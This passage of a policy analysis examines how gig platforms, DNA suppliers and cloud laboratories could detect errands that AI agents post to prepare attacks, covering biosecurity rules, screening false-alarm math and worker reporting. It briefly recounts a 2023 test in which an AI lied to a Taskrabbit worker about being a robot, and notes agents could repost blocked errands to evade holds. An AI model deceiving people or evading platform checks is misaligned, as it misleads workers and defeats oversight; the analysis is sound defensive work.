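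Requirements still differ between EU countries. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act*, proposed on 16 December 2025, would introduce common rules for a short list of "biotechnology products of concern", including certain DNA sequences and the machines that can make them. For each transaction, sellers would have to verify the customer's identity and assess whether the customer has a "legitimate need". They would also have to refuse suspicious transactions and report them within 24 hours. Sellers of explosives precursors may refuse suspicious transactions but don't have to. Health ministers held their first policy debate on the proposal on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions on regulation*.

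The UK government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes initiatives in the UK, the EU and New Zealand as parallel to the American one. She argues that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the American market.

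### When the buyer is not the user

US guidance already covers cases where the person who orders DNA is not the one who uses it. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), recommends verifying that each recipient, including the end user, is legitimate, and recording transfers. This is the right principle for a hired intermediary, but the supplier can verify the end user only if it knows there is one.

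The EU proposal would address this by requiring anyone who supplies a product of concern to a person outside their own organisation to carry out the same checks as a commercial seller. A gig worker who forwarded such a product would therefore have to obtain proof of the requester's identity, affiliation and intended use, and judge whether the need was legitimate. Hardly any gig worker could do this, so in practice the rule would make forwarding a listed product for a stranger unlawful, and a platform could tell workers so.

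The new American policy may have a similar effect inside universities. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because the university could lose its grants, its purchasing office has a strong reason to ask why a staff member is ordering something for an outsider.

### Contract and remotely operated laboratories

Someone who wants laboratory work done can use an organisation instead of hiring an individual. A contract research organisation carries out experiments for clients, and a cloud laboratory lets clients run automated equipment remotely through software. AI agents could use a cloud laboratory much as they use a gig platform, by sending instructions through an API.

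Rules written for sellers of DNA fit contract laboratories poorly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the 2024 American framework lists the required actions as obligations for companies that provide DNA and for manufacturers of synthesis machines. When a contract laboratory buys DNA for a client's project, the supplier checks the laboratory as its customer, and checking the client is largely left to the laboratory. California's law expressly excludes the activities of customers who are not themselves suppliers, such as drug screening and preclinical tests, which are routine work for many contract laboratories.

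The EU proposal would go somewhat further, because it would let only people with a legitimate need use a product of concern. A contract laboratory would need the product only for its client's project, so it would presumably have to find out what the project was for. It would also have to check any client it shipped a listed product to. It is less clear what the laboratory would have to check if it sent back only data.

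Little public information exists about what contract and cloud laboratories now ask clients. A contract laboratory generally needs to know who will sign the contract and pay the invoice, and its scientists have to understand the work before they can do it. They are therefore more likely to recognise a strange request than workers on an errand platform. A cloud laboratory could lose that advantage if software passed a client's instructions directly to the machines. NTI reports that the new American policy requires benchtop synthesis machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. A cloud laboratory could apply the same principle to its own equipment and have a scientist review any job the software could not clear.

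### Evidence on customer checks

There is little public evidence on how well customer screening works. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece from 2026, argues that customer verification needs to become more consistent and that rules without audits or consequences are little better than voluntary guidelines. This is a plausible account of a practice that developed voluntarily, but the piece doesn't measure how many unsuitable customers suppliers accept or how many suitable ones they turn away.

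*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio presumably thinks the industry has not yet reached the first goal. If the 90% applied only to companies that screen, about 72% of all companies (0.8 × 0.9) would both screen and pass the test. The share of orders they handle could be much higher, since a few large manufacturers may make most of the DNA.

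The accuracy goal covers only sequence screening, and there is no matching figure for customer screening. Customer screening is harder to score because reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether a two-person company has a legitimate need, while a tester can compare a supplier's answer about a sequence with an agreed list. As a result, we know least about the performance of customer screening, which is the check that a hired intermediary makes less reliable.

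Better evidence may come from government testing. Under the American policy, NIST will test both suppliers and screening software, and the EU proposal would let national inspectors make test purchases. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave a malicious buyer unsure which suppliers might let an order through, which is a good reason not to publish results for individual companies. Regulators could still publish the overall share of unsuitable customers that suppliers turned away and the share of lawful customers they delayed.

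### Official warning signs and the customers who share them

The EU proposal lists warning signs that sellers and online marketplaces should consider, though lawful customers can show any of them. Most are familiar from the rules on explosives precursors, but several concern the customer's connection to science.

| Sign in the EU proposal | Lawful customer who might show it | What could settle it |
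|---|---|---|
| An affiliation the seller cannot verify | A start-up founded last month | Registration documents and a named director |
| Delivery to a home address | A founder who has not yet rented premises | Delivery to a laboratory that agrees to host the work |
| No apparent link to life science | An artist working with a community laboratory | Confirmation from the laboratory's manager |
| A use that does not match the customer's job | A student on a project in another department | Confirmation from the supervisor |
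| A new recipient name after the order | A research group whose technician has left | A call to the institution |
| A personal card for an institutional purchase | A researcher who will claim the money back | Confirmation from the finance office |

A community laboratory is a shared workspace where members of the public can do biology, often without a degree or an employer in the field. Its members would look suspicious if they ordered as individuals, but the laboratory can show a seller its address, legal registration and safety arrangements. It therefore makes sense for the laboratory to place the order and take responsibility for it. The EU proposal would keep listed products of concern away from the general public, but it would not restrict the many unlisted products.

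Start-ups and students have more trouble showing experience. Under the proposal, sellers would consider credentials such as academic publications and a track record, and a new company or a first-year student may have neither. But sellers would have to consider all the relevant circumstances, so a missing publication should not be decisive. The burden would also fall mainly on the first order, because a seller who had verified a customer within the past five years would not have to repeat the check unless the new order differed significantly from earlier ones.

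The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, proposes going further than the European Commission by licensing the end users who may receive products of concern, as the EU does with drug precursors. A licence would help with hired intermediaries because it would belong to the person who uses the product, even if someone else placed the order. But licences could be slow to obtain, and the delay would affect small laboratories most.

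### What a gig platform can add

A gig platform can help with the customer check, because it may know that the person named on the order is acting for someone else. The platform has the requester's account and instructions, while the supplier has the sequence and the worker's details. The platform cannot help with sequence screening, because its staff are not qualified to judge a sequence and the task description would rarely contain one.

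If a university has ordered biological material in its own name and wants a worker to carry it across town, the supplier has already had the chance to check the right customer, and the platform only needs to confirm that the university posted the task. But if a requester wants a worker to order the material in the worker's name, the platform may be the only company that knows the supplier is checking the wrong person. Platforms could reasonably prohibit such tasks, because a legitimate laboratory can open an account with a supplier, and a customer too small to do so can order through a host laboratory. The prohibition would not help when a task mentions only "a parcel", because the platform could not distinguish it from any other delivery.

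Bench work needs a different approach because hiring a freelance scientist is normal. The scientist is usually the best person to judge the request, if they know who the client is and what the whole project is for. A platform could require the requester to tell the scientist both before work starts.

Platforms should refer doubtful tasks to someone competent to judge them. If a requester wants a worker to accept a refrigerated laboratory delivery at home and post it on two days later, platform staff could hold the task and ask for the name of the receiving organisation, the supplier and the order number. If the requester names a university or company, staff could call its biosafety officer, who oversees the safe handling of biological materials, on a number found independently. The officer can say whether the project exists and whether anyone authorised the delivery.

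If there is no such officer, the platform could contact the supplier's screening team. It would need to share only the order number and the fact that the named recipient plans to pass the goods on. The supplier can compare this with what the customer said about the intended use, stop the shipment if the two conflict, and report the order. In the United States, reports of flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. The EU proposal would have each country set up a contact point with direct links to the police. The platform should go to the police itself if it has separate evidence of a threat to life.

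These calls should happen before a worker accepts the task. Some laboratory materials spoil within days, so a late review could ruin a lawful customer's order. It could also leave a worker at home with a box nobody has cleared.

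## Automated screening of task postings and the problem of false alarms

Platform staff can call a biosafety officer about a doubtful delivery, but on a large platform, software first has to pick that delivery out from all the others. Screening software can be good at finding common abuse, such as scams and fake accounts, but attacks are so rare that most of the tasks it flagged as possible attacks would be lawful.

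### Rules, language models and account history

A rule is a fixed condition that a task either meets or doesn't, such as a banned word in the title. Rules cost little money to run, and a platform can easily explain them to a requester. But they are applied very literally, so a rule against the word "shoot" will flag a photographer's posting for an assistant at a wedding shoot.

A language model can check a whole posting against the platform's written policy. It would normally interpret "shoot" in a wedding posting as photography, and it can handle slang, spelling mistakes and many languages. But it can only use the text it receives, and postings for lawful errands rarely mention their purpose.

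A requester's account history, including their other tasks, payments and complaints, can reveal a pattern that no single posting shows. For example, Upwork (2026) describes in its transparency report for 2025 how it began looking for clients who advertise "ghost jobs" with no intention of hiring. One job that closes without a hire is weak evidence of this, because honest clients change their minds. Upwork warns clients who consistently close jobs without hiring, and blocks their accounts if they continue. This method is weakest for new accounts, which have no history to check.

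### What platforms say they do

Upwork uses all three methods. According to Upwork, language models evaluate every new job post, and there were more than two million in 2025. They found nearly 40,000 violating jobs that other models and user reports had missed. Other checks look for signs of malicious behaviour when someone opens an account, posts a job or sends a message. Software alone enforced about 37% of the job post takedowns that automated models proposed, and human reviewers checked the rest.

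Fiverr's automated screening combines suspicious keywords, hard-coded rules and models based on past decisions by human reviewers, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024*. If a result doesn't reach a set threshold, a person reviews it. Terac checks every task before launch and again whenever the requester changes the text. If the check fails to run, the task doesn't launch. Amazon Mechanical Turk reserves the right to block a transaction on suspicion alone, but its policy doesn't explain how it looks for suspicious tasks.

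These descriptions include little information about how often the systems are wrong. The European Commission says that the annual reports required under EU law since February 2024 should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Fiverr's report for 2024 gives no error rate, and neither does Upwork's for 2025. In its report for 2024, Upwork said it tracked precision and false positives by checking samples of automated decisions, but it didn't publish the results.

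Upwork's published standard requires models that judge job posts to be at least 90% accurate for mild actions, such as an educational message, and at least 95% accurate for permanent blocks. The company doesn't define accuracy. If it means the share of enforcement decisions that are correct, as many as one in 20 automated permanent blocks could be wrong. If it means the share of all posts that the model classifies correctly, the standard would be useless for detecting attacks, since a model that never flagged anything would be almost 100% accurate.

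Appeals give a rough idea of platforms' mistakes. Upwork approved 32,980 of 110,487 appeals (30%) in 2025, and in 2024 it approved 41% of appeals against permanent suspensions. In the EU, Fiverr reversed 17% of the account blocks that users appealed in 2024. None of these percentages is an error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, though some of them give up. An approved appeal also doesn't always mean that the platform made a mistake. In 2024, about 96% of Upwork users who successfully appealed temporary suspensions did so by completing a required step.

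There is less information about platforms for physical errands. Upwork accepts only professional work that people can do remotely, so its figures don't cover shopping trips or parcels. Taskrabbit's page about the EU's Digital Services Act gives only the number of users. RentAHuman's homepage mentions profile verification, proof of work and escrow but not task screening, although the company may screen tasks without advertising it. The most detailed public test of screening on a marketplace for physical errands therefore comes from outside researchers.

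### The rule test on RentAHuman

The 303 postings that Mehta and Deshkumar studied were all the bounties publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Their two coders disagreed on whether 24 of them were relevant to security, and discussed each one. If they still couldn't agree, they counted the posting as not relevant. They then sorted the relevant postings into six classes of abuse:

- **Reconnaissance and verification (12 postings).** Seven came from an automated service that paid workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another asked for photographs of a glacier with location data.
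- **Account fraud (8).** Requesters wanted workers to create email or financial accounts in bulk.
- **Social media manipulation (5).** One campaign offered 500 people $1 each to follow an account.
- **Referral fraud (5).** Workers had to join financial or cryptocurrency services through the requester's referral link.
- **Identity proxy (4).** One requester offered $60 an hour to someone who would pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings.
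- **One-time passcodes (1).** The requester offered $60 for help with login codes.

The researchers then wrote seven screening rules and ran them on all 303 postings.

| What the rule looks for | Flags | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Contact or payment outside the platform | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Help with passcodes or login checks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
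| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Many places at low pay | 35 | 34 | 1 |
| Paid social media following | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Any of the seven** | **52** | **51** | **1** |

The rows add up to more than 52 because some postings matched several rules. Of the 52 flags, 51 were correct, for a precision of 98%. The researchers concluded that even basic screening would catch the most blatant abuse, and that RentAHuman didn't appear to have any such screening. Requests for 100 new accounts with shared passwords had stayed on the site for as long as the requester wanted. The researchers called their rules a minimum baseline and recommended adding machine-learning classifiers.

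### Problems with the test

The main problem is that the researchers tested the rules on the same postings they used to write them. They argue that they avoided circularity by labeling the postings before writing the rules. This kept the rules from influencing the original labels, but the researchers still knew which postings the rules needed to catch. A fair test would use postings from a later month.

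The rules also affected some of the labels. They flagged two postings that one coder had considered borderline, and the researchers then re-examined these and counted them as security-relevant. If the two were harmless, there were three false positives instead of one. The researchers also excluded obvious test and spam postings from the false-positive count.

The rule that flags postings offering many places at low pay produced 34 of the 51 correct flags, and the other six rules together added only the other 17. This rule is sensible for detecting bulk fraud, but it would also flag a student who pays 200 people a dollar each to answer a short questionnaire. It would rarely help to detect an attack, because an errand such as collecting a parcel usually needs one person.

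Several of the study's numbers are inconsistent. The six classes contain 35 postings, or perhaps 33, since the coders put two postings in two classes each, but the test counts 51 abusive postings. The paper doesn't explain what made the other 16 or more abusive. If only the postings in a named class were abusive, the precision would be at most 67%.

The reported agreement between the coders, a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, is also too high for 24 disagreements in 303 postings. Kappa could reach at most about 0.84, and only if the coders marked around half of the postings as relevant. If they marked about a sixth, which is closer to the final count, it would be about 0.72. That is still fairly good agreement, but it suggests that the labels depended more on individual judgement than the paper implies.

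The paper also reports that 14 postings, or 8.3%, required someone on site. Fourteen is 4.6% of 303 but 8.3% of the 168 postings that were still open, so the percentage may be based on the open postings alone. Either way, the sample contains very few of the tasks that matter most for physical attacks.

None of the seven rules checks for physical danger. One posting asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face, which could endanger that person. According to the paper, every security-relevant posting triggered at least one rule, so this one must have too. The trigger was presumably the pay, the number of places or a request for outside contact, since no rule covers tracking someone down.

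The study is therefore reasonable evidence that simple rules can find crude, high-volume fraud on a site with little moderation. It doesn't show how well those rules would find an errand that helps someone carry out an attack.

### Earlier measurements of abusive gig work

Researchers found a lot of abuse on gig platforms long before AI agents could post tasks. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) collected 842,199 jobs posted on Freelancer.com over seven years. They sorted a random sample of 2,000 by hand and judged 29% abusive, 65% legitimate and the rest unclear. Most of the abusive jobs involved manipulating search results, while others involved solving CAPTCHAs or creating accounts in bulk.

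Motoyama and colleagues used keywords to find clear examples of each kind of abuse, trained classifiers on those examples, and applied the classifiers to every job in their collection. They acknowledged that this would miss some jobs that lacked the typical words. The method also needs clear examples, which exist for bulk account creation but not for errands that serve attacks.

*Bad Job*, a 2021 US Federal Trade Commission study by Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino, recorded 2,609 campaigns on three smaller microtask sites over about a month in early 2020. A campaign is one posting that can offer the same task to many workers. Of these campaigns, 1,526 related to search results and 1,300 to social media, with many in both groups. One employer posted 1,033 campaigns on the largest site, over 40% of that site's total. Investigating that account would have been much more efficient than judging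 each of its campaigns separately.

Yeung and colleagues also used keywords to sort the campaigns, then checked every category by hand. They warned against treating these as a reliable classifier, because they hadn't tested the keywords on separate data. The same warning applies to the RentAHuman rules, which come from a much smaller sample.

The share of abusive work differs greatly between platforms. Yeung and colleagues cite an earlier study that put it at 12% on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2011, down from 41% the year before, and at 70% to 95% on four alternative sites. Where most postings are abusive, most of those flagged by even a crude filter will be abusive too. On a site with less abuse, a much larger share of the same filter's flags would be false alarms, even if its error rates for abusive and legitimate postings stayed the same.

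### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

The share of all tasks that really serve an attack is called the base rate. It affects a filter's precision, which is the share of flagged tasks that really are harmful:

precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of harmful tasks that the filter flags, and *f* is the share of lawful tasks that it flags by mistake.

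On RentAHuman, the rules wrongly flagged one of the 252 postings that the researchers considered harmless, so the false-positive rate *f* was about 0.4%. Suppose a large platform handles 10 million tasks a month, 10 of which serve an attack, and uses a filter that has the same false-positive rate and catches 90% of the attack tasks. The real number of attack tasks is unknown.

The filter would correctly flag nine tasks, but it would also flag about 40,000 lawful ones (0.4% of nearly 10 million). Only about one flag in 4,400 would be correct. The RentAHuman rules had a precision of 98% because Mehta and Deshkumar counted one posting in six as abusive, whereas only one task in a million serves an attack in this example.

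Catching more of the harmful tasks would barely improve precision. Even if the filter caught all 10, only one flag in 4,000 would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more, since halving them would roughly double precision. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one lawful task in a million.

The 0.4% is very uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm. A sample of 252 can't rule out a true rate of about 2%, which would mean 200,000 false flags a month. The rate could also be much lower.

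If a reviewer needs 10 minutes for each flag, 40,000 flags would take about 6,700 hours a month. That is full-time work for 48 people, assuming each spends 140 hours a month on reviews. Upwork gives a median of 22 minutes for reviewing a user report, but this may include the time before anyone opened the report.

Screening is much easier for smaller platforms. Upwork gets two million job posts a year, or about 170,000 a month, so a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce about 670 false flags a month, which one reviewer could handle. RentAHuman could have done without a filter in February, since one person spending two minutes on each posting could have read all 303 in about 10 hours. A low base rate of suspicious tasks is therefore not a good reason for a small marketplace to leave its postings unreviewed.

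### Adding a second check

A platform can run a second check on the flagged tasks before a person sees them. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones. About eight correct flags and 400 false ones would remain, so one in 50 would be correct. Reviewing them would take about 68 hours a month. The platform would miss one more harmful task, since the two checks together would catch 81% of harmful tasks instead of 90%.

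This calculation assumes that the checks make mistakes independently, but whatever causes a mistake in the first check may also cause one in the second. If one language model flags a theatre company's request for fake weapons, another model that reads the same text may flag it too.

Suppose a tenth of the false alarms are tasks like this, which both checks always flag, and the second check still removes 99% of the others. That would leave 4,000 false alarms from the first group and 360 from the second, so only one flag in 540 would be correct.

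| Screening | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | Review time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 40,000 | 1 in 4,400 | 6,700 hours |
| Two independent checks | 8 | 400 | 1 in 50 | 68 hours |
| Two checks with some shared mistakes | 8 | 4,360 | 1 in 540 | 730 hours |

The second check should therefore use different information from the first. After a language model has screened the posting, the platform could look at the account's payments or ask the recipient whether they expect a delivery. Running another model on the same posting would probably add less. A platform can measure the overlap by running both checks on a sample of tasks known to be lawful and counting how many both flag.

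### The dispute over terrorism data mining

Americans argued about the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US government considered searching large databases for signs of terrorism. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this would not work.

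Their first objection was that there are too few terrorist attacks to learn from. Companies that detect credit card fraud have thousands of new examples every year, whereas each major attack is different. Searching for anything unusual isn't a good substitute, because most people are unusual in some way.

Their second objection was about false alarms, which they illustrated with a medical test that detects 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly reports it in 1% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, testing 300 million people would find 297,000 cases, but nearly three million healthy people would need a biopsy to rule it out. In screening for terrorists, the equivalent of that biopsy is investigating an innocent person.

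Jonas and Harper also described a real attempt. After the attacks, the owner of a data company used details that included religion and ethnicity to list the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. Five were among the hijackers, so more than 99% of the list was wrong, even though he already knew who had carried out the attacks. Five in 1,200 is much better than a random selection, but this is weak evidence that the method would find future attackers. Selecting people by religion or ethnicity is also discriminatory.

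Security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006) that data mining works well for credit card fraud because a false alarm leads only to a phone call from the card company. He thought people should investigate possible plots and direct the computers, instead of using computers to choose whom to investigate.

*Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Schneier, 2006) presents a calculation for a hypothetical surveillance system that catches 90% of terrorists and wrongly identifies one innocent person in 100,000. About 23% of the people it identified would be terrorists, and the post calls such a system useless. That seems too harsh, because almost any platform would want to follow up every flag if one in four led to a real plot. The post's conclusion makes more sense if every flag leads to invasive surveillance or an arrest.

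Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, replied to Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, agreed that a single search of the whole population would produce mostly false alarms. In his example, a search that was 99.9% accurate would still select 100 innocent people for every terrorist. But he argued that real systems work in stages. They start with a group in which the base rate is higher, apply a check that takes little effort, and use more demanding or invasive checks only on those who remain.

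To deal with the lack of past attacks, Taipale also suggested that a system could look for the activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft, buying weapons or watching a target, which are more common than attacks. The system could combine several independent models, each trained to find one of these activities. A match should lead only to further checks and should never count as proof of guilt.

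The two sides agreed on more than their language suggested. Jonas and Harper made an exception for data already known to contain many real cases, similar to Taipale's higher-risk group. Taipale quoted an earlier comment by Jonas that data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding which of many suspects to investigate first. They still disagreed about whether analysts could find a suitable group and combine enough independent checks. Taipale acknowledged that his approach needed more research in real detection systems.

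Taipale's reply is less helpful for gig platforms because many of the early activities he listed are crimes, or at least rare. On a gig platform, preparation for an attack may involve collecting a parcel or photographing a street, which thousands of people do every day. A model trained to recognise parcel collections would find them easily but would still raise false alarms about innocent ones. His approach is more promising for unusual tasks, such as buying a regulated chemical product or forwarding a laboratory delivery.

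### Narrow triggers and cheap questions

A platform can raise the base rate by screening only the types of task most likely to be harmful. Suppose that 1% of the 10 million tasks, or 100,000, involve purchases, deliveries or locations that official guidance treats as sensitive, and that six of the 10 harmful tasks are among them. The same filter would produce about five correct flags and 400 false ones, so about one flag in 75 would be correct. This requires no second check, but the platform would not screen the other four harmful tasks.

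The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in this group, because lawful tasks there look more like harmful ones. A farm and a bomb-maker could order the same product. If the filter wrongly flagged 4% of these lawful tasks instead of 0.4%, only one flag in about 740 would be correct. A narrow trigger therefore works best with a question that can separate lawful tasks from harmful ones, such as which business the goods are for.

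The cost of following up matters as much as the precision. A follow-up is worthwhile if

*P* × *r* × *V* > *C*

where *P* is the precision, *r* is the chance that the follow-up exposes a harmful task, *V* is the value of stopping it, and *C* is the cost of each follow-up, including the cost to lawful users. With one correct flag in 4,400 and 10 minutes for each review, a platform would spend about 740 hours for every harmful task that reached a reviewer. At an assumed $40 an hour, that is about $30,000. This would be a reasonable price for a good chance of preventing a murder.

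But reviewers may not have a good chance of recognising a harmful errand, because they would have to pick it out from thousands of lawful ones with little more information than the filter had. If they recognised one in 10, the cost for each detected task would rise to about $300,000. This chance, *r*, is probably the most important unknown, and no public study has measured it for gig tasks.

Automated questions reduce *C*. If the platform sent a two-minute question for each of the 40,000 flagged tasks, requesters would spend about 1,300 hours answering, but only one task in 250 would get a question. Staff would review only the tasks whose requesters didn't answer or gave answers that didn't match other records. A platform couldn't suspend 40,000 accounts a month on the same evidence, because nearly all the suspended customers would be innocent.

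Attack preparations may also involve several tasks, so a platform can use a stricter filter that raises fewer false alarms, even if it misses most individual tasks. Suppose a plot includes five errands on one platform and the filter has a 30% chance of catching each one. If the detections are independent, the platform has an 83% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.7⁵), and it could then look at the account's other tasks. The 83% is optimistic because the detections are unlikely to be independent. A planner whose first errand looks ordinary may write the others in the same way.

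### Measuring whether reports are useful

Banks have a similar system on a much larger scale. Their software flags unusual payments, staff look into them, and the bank sends a report to the authorities if it suspects a crime. A bank can face serious penalties for failing to report a suspicious payment, while an unnecessary report mostly takes up the authorities' time, so banks have a reason to report too much. A gig platform required to report suspected threats would have the same incentive.

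The number of reports is a poor measure of success. A better measure is the share of reports that told investigators something they didn't already know and helped them find or stop a crime. Investigators could check this for a random sample of reports, including those nobody had opened. They could also check whether the platform had flagged any of the tasks in known plots beforehand, which would help show what the system misses.

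Platforms could collect this evidence from the start by giving each report a reference number and asking the police to mark it "useful", "already known" or "no crime found". The police may not be able to share details of an open case, but even yearly totals of these results for each type of flag would show which rules rarely produced useful reports.

### Searching from a lead

Jonas and Harper thought investigators should start with a known suspect and follow the connections. Before the 2001 attacks, US agencies had information about two of the hijackers. The hijackers had shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card when they booked flights, so finding one could have led investigators to others. Jonas and Harper admitted that these connections are easier to see in hindsight.

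A gig platform could use its records in the same way. If the police or a worker raised a specific concern about one errand, staff could look for other tasks with the same account, payment card or destination. They might read 20 tasks instead of 40,000, and they would know what they were looking for. Some connections would be innocent, such as a card shared by a family or an office, but a reviewer could check these few by hand.

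This kind of search avoids most of the base-rate problem because a crime is already much more likely when there is a lead. Even if only one lead in 100 were correct, that would be 10,000 times the base rate in the earlier example. The difficulty is getting a lead before the errand is finished.

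## Reports from workers

Workers can supply leads because they are present while the task is under way. The platform has the posting and the account's history, but the worker meets the people involved, handles the items and hears when the instructions change.

### What workers notice

Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Uber driver says routine delivery turned into drug discovery* describes a driver named Rosa, who had completed nearly 5,000 trips since 2019. One April evening she accepted an Uber delivery of a package she thought contained gym shoes. After rolling up her windows, she noticed a strong smell. She said the customer was following her car in the app and then told her to take the package somewhere else. She called the police, who found suspected drugs in the box.

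A text filter would have found little to flag, because the order was for an ordinary delivery. Rosa was suspicious because the package didn't smell of shoes and the destination changed halfway, both of which someone else could check. A worker may also find that the "office" at the drop-off address is an empty plot, or that the person waiting there doesn't know the name on the order.

On a marketplace where AI agents hire people, the person at a handover may be another hired worker. By talking, the two may learn that neither has met the requester or knows what the package is for, which they could not have learned from either posting. A requester's answers in a chat are less informative. In the 2023 test, the Taskrabbit worker asked whether the customer was a robot, received a plausible lie and carried on.

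Uber requires senders to seal packages securely, so a courier can judge only the outside. The courier may smell cannabis but would not detect a GPS tracker inside car parts like those in the Stuttgart case. Worker reports are therefore most useful when an errand looks wrong on the spot, and they will miss a harmful errand that looks normal throughout.

### Why workers stay silent

Another Uber courier, in Atlanta, recognised the smell of marijuana, delivered the package anyway and told nobody. "I didn't want to get caught with it," he told WSB-TV in 2025. Other drivers feared retaliation, because the app shows customers their first name, their car and its number plate.

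WSB-TV obtained three police reports about such deliveries. One driver called the police, one brought the package to police headquarters, and officers stopped the third in traffic. The police concluded that all three had carried the drugs unknowingly and charged none of them. This is only mildly reassuring, since a story about unwitting couriers is less likely to include a driver who was charged. The law also gives workers a reason to stop, since someone who becomes suspicious and carries on may lose the protection of innocent agency.

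Workers who abandon a suspicious task can lose money or access to the platform. On the errand platform Airtasker, workers who cancel a task after accepting it pay a fee, and repeated cancellations can lead to a ban. DoorDash, a large American delivery company, may deactivate couriers whose completion rate falls below a threshold. These rules protect customers from workers who don't turn up, but without an exception they also penalise workers who abandon suspicious errands. The City of San Francisco (2023) sensibly advises gig workers not to put themselves in danger to avoid a bad rating, but a bad rating still counts against the worker.

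Losing the account is worse. Rosa said she pressed Uber's safety button and nothing happened, and that Uber blocked her account after she went to the police. The company later restored it on condition that she get her brakes fixed and her oil changed, which she said it had not required before. Uber said it had banned the customer but didn't explain the block in its statement. This is one person's report, but drivers who hear it may well decide to keep quiet. Krystal Kauffman, an organiser for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told Computer Weekly that even a fairly short suspension there could mean two weeks without pay and late fees on bills.

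Some workers try to report suspicious tasks but struggle to reach the platform. In 2022, six drivers in the United States and Australia told NBC News about deliveries they suspected contained drugs. One had tried to contact Uber, mostly without success, according to Entrepreneur.

Workers who have uncertain immigration status or are using a friend's account have a further reason not to report, because speaking to the police about a stranger's parcel puts them at personal risk. A platform can't promise what the police will ask, but it can accept the report itself and avoid passing on the worker's details unless investigators need them. Workers who aren't confident in their English may also be reluctant to call. One of the drivers in the WSB-TV report did call, but apologised to the officer for his English.

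Many workers also don't know what counts as suspicious. *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor*, an appeal from Ukraine's security service (SBU), asks people to report strangers who offer "easy money" or want them to deliver an unknown parcel, photograph a building or buy certain materials from a construction store. This is good advice for a teenager who gets such an offer on Telegram, but it is too broad for couriers, who would have to report most of their jobs. Gig workers need examples of mismatches, such as a package that differs from its description or a drop-off point where nobody is expecting it.

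### What happens after a report

Taskrabbit has the closest existing model for letting workers stop a task without losing pay. When a worker on its delivery service finds a prohibited item and follows the reporting steps, the company charges the customer the full price of the task as a cancellation fee and compensates the worker. Support usually replies within an hour, which is fast enough for a long job such as moving a piano but too slow for a short errand like the Barcelona drink delivery. The pay rule also covers only prohibited tasks, so a worker who stopped a lawful but suspicious errand could not rely on it.

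In its community standards, Taskrabbit tells users to contact the emergency services first in an emergency, and the company once they are safe. It promises to then investigate and take "appropriate action", but doesn't specify what that would be.

Amazon Mechanical Turk permanently closed on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026), but its reporting system had two useful features. The platform's *FAQs* told workers that they could report a suspicious task from its preview page, before accepting it, and that returning a task would not affect their rating. However, according to the workers' group Turkopticon, workers could report only tasks and not requesters, and many tasks that broke the rules stayed up for a while. On a platform where the pattern across an account matters more than any one posting, a report should lead to a review of the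 whole account.

DoorDash describes more fully what happens after a report. According to its *SafeDash Reporting*, a courier selects the delivery and a reason in the app, then sees the possible next steps and an estimated time for a phone call or email. *SafeChat*, which covers abusive messages, says the safety team will review the conduct and may remove the customer. The courier can drop the order without affecting their rating, the customer doesn't learn who complained, and the two will not be matched again. Neither page gives the number of reports or the share that led to action.

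These protections suit a customer who sends insults, but two of them would work badly for a suspicious errand. DoorDash asks the customer to stop using offensive language, and a similar message about a suspicious package would warn a malicious requester. Keeping the customer away from one courier leaves them free to hire another while the review continues. An AI agent could repost the errand within seconds, so a hold should apply to the errand and any close copies of it.

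Reports are also hard to keep anonymous when only one courier has handled the package. If the platform bans the customer the same evening, the customer can guess who complained. When there is no immediate danger, the platform could delay the ban or give a neutral reason for the interruption in service, such as a routine check.

Uber tells senders in *I had an issue with my package delivery* that drivers may cancel a request for any reason, but the sender can then order another driver. Uber also encourages drivers who suspect that a package contains illegal items to take it to the police. That may be reasonable for drugs, but it would be dangerous for an explosive device. In March 2025, according to the SBU's *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026), Russian intelligence remotely detonated a device that two teenagers were carrying near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk, killing the 17-year-old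 and seriously injuring the 15-year-old. They had answered an offer of easy money on Telegram. A worker who fears that an object is dangerous should therefore move away from it and call the emergency services.

### Evidence from tip lines and campaigns

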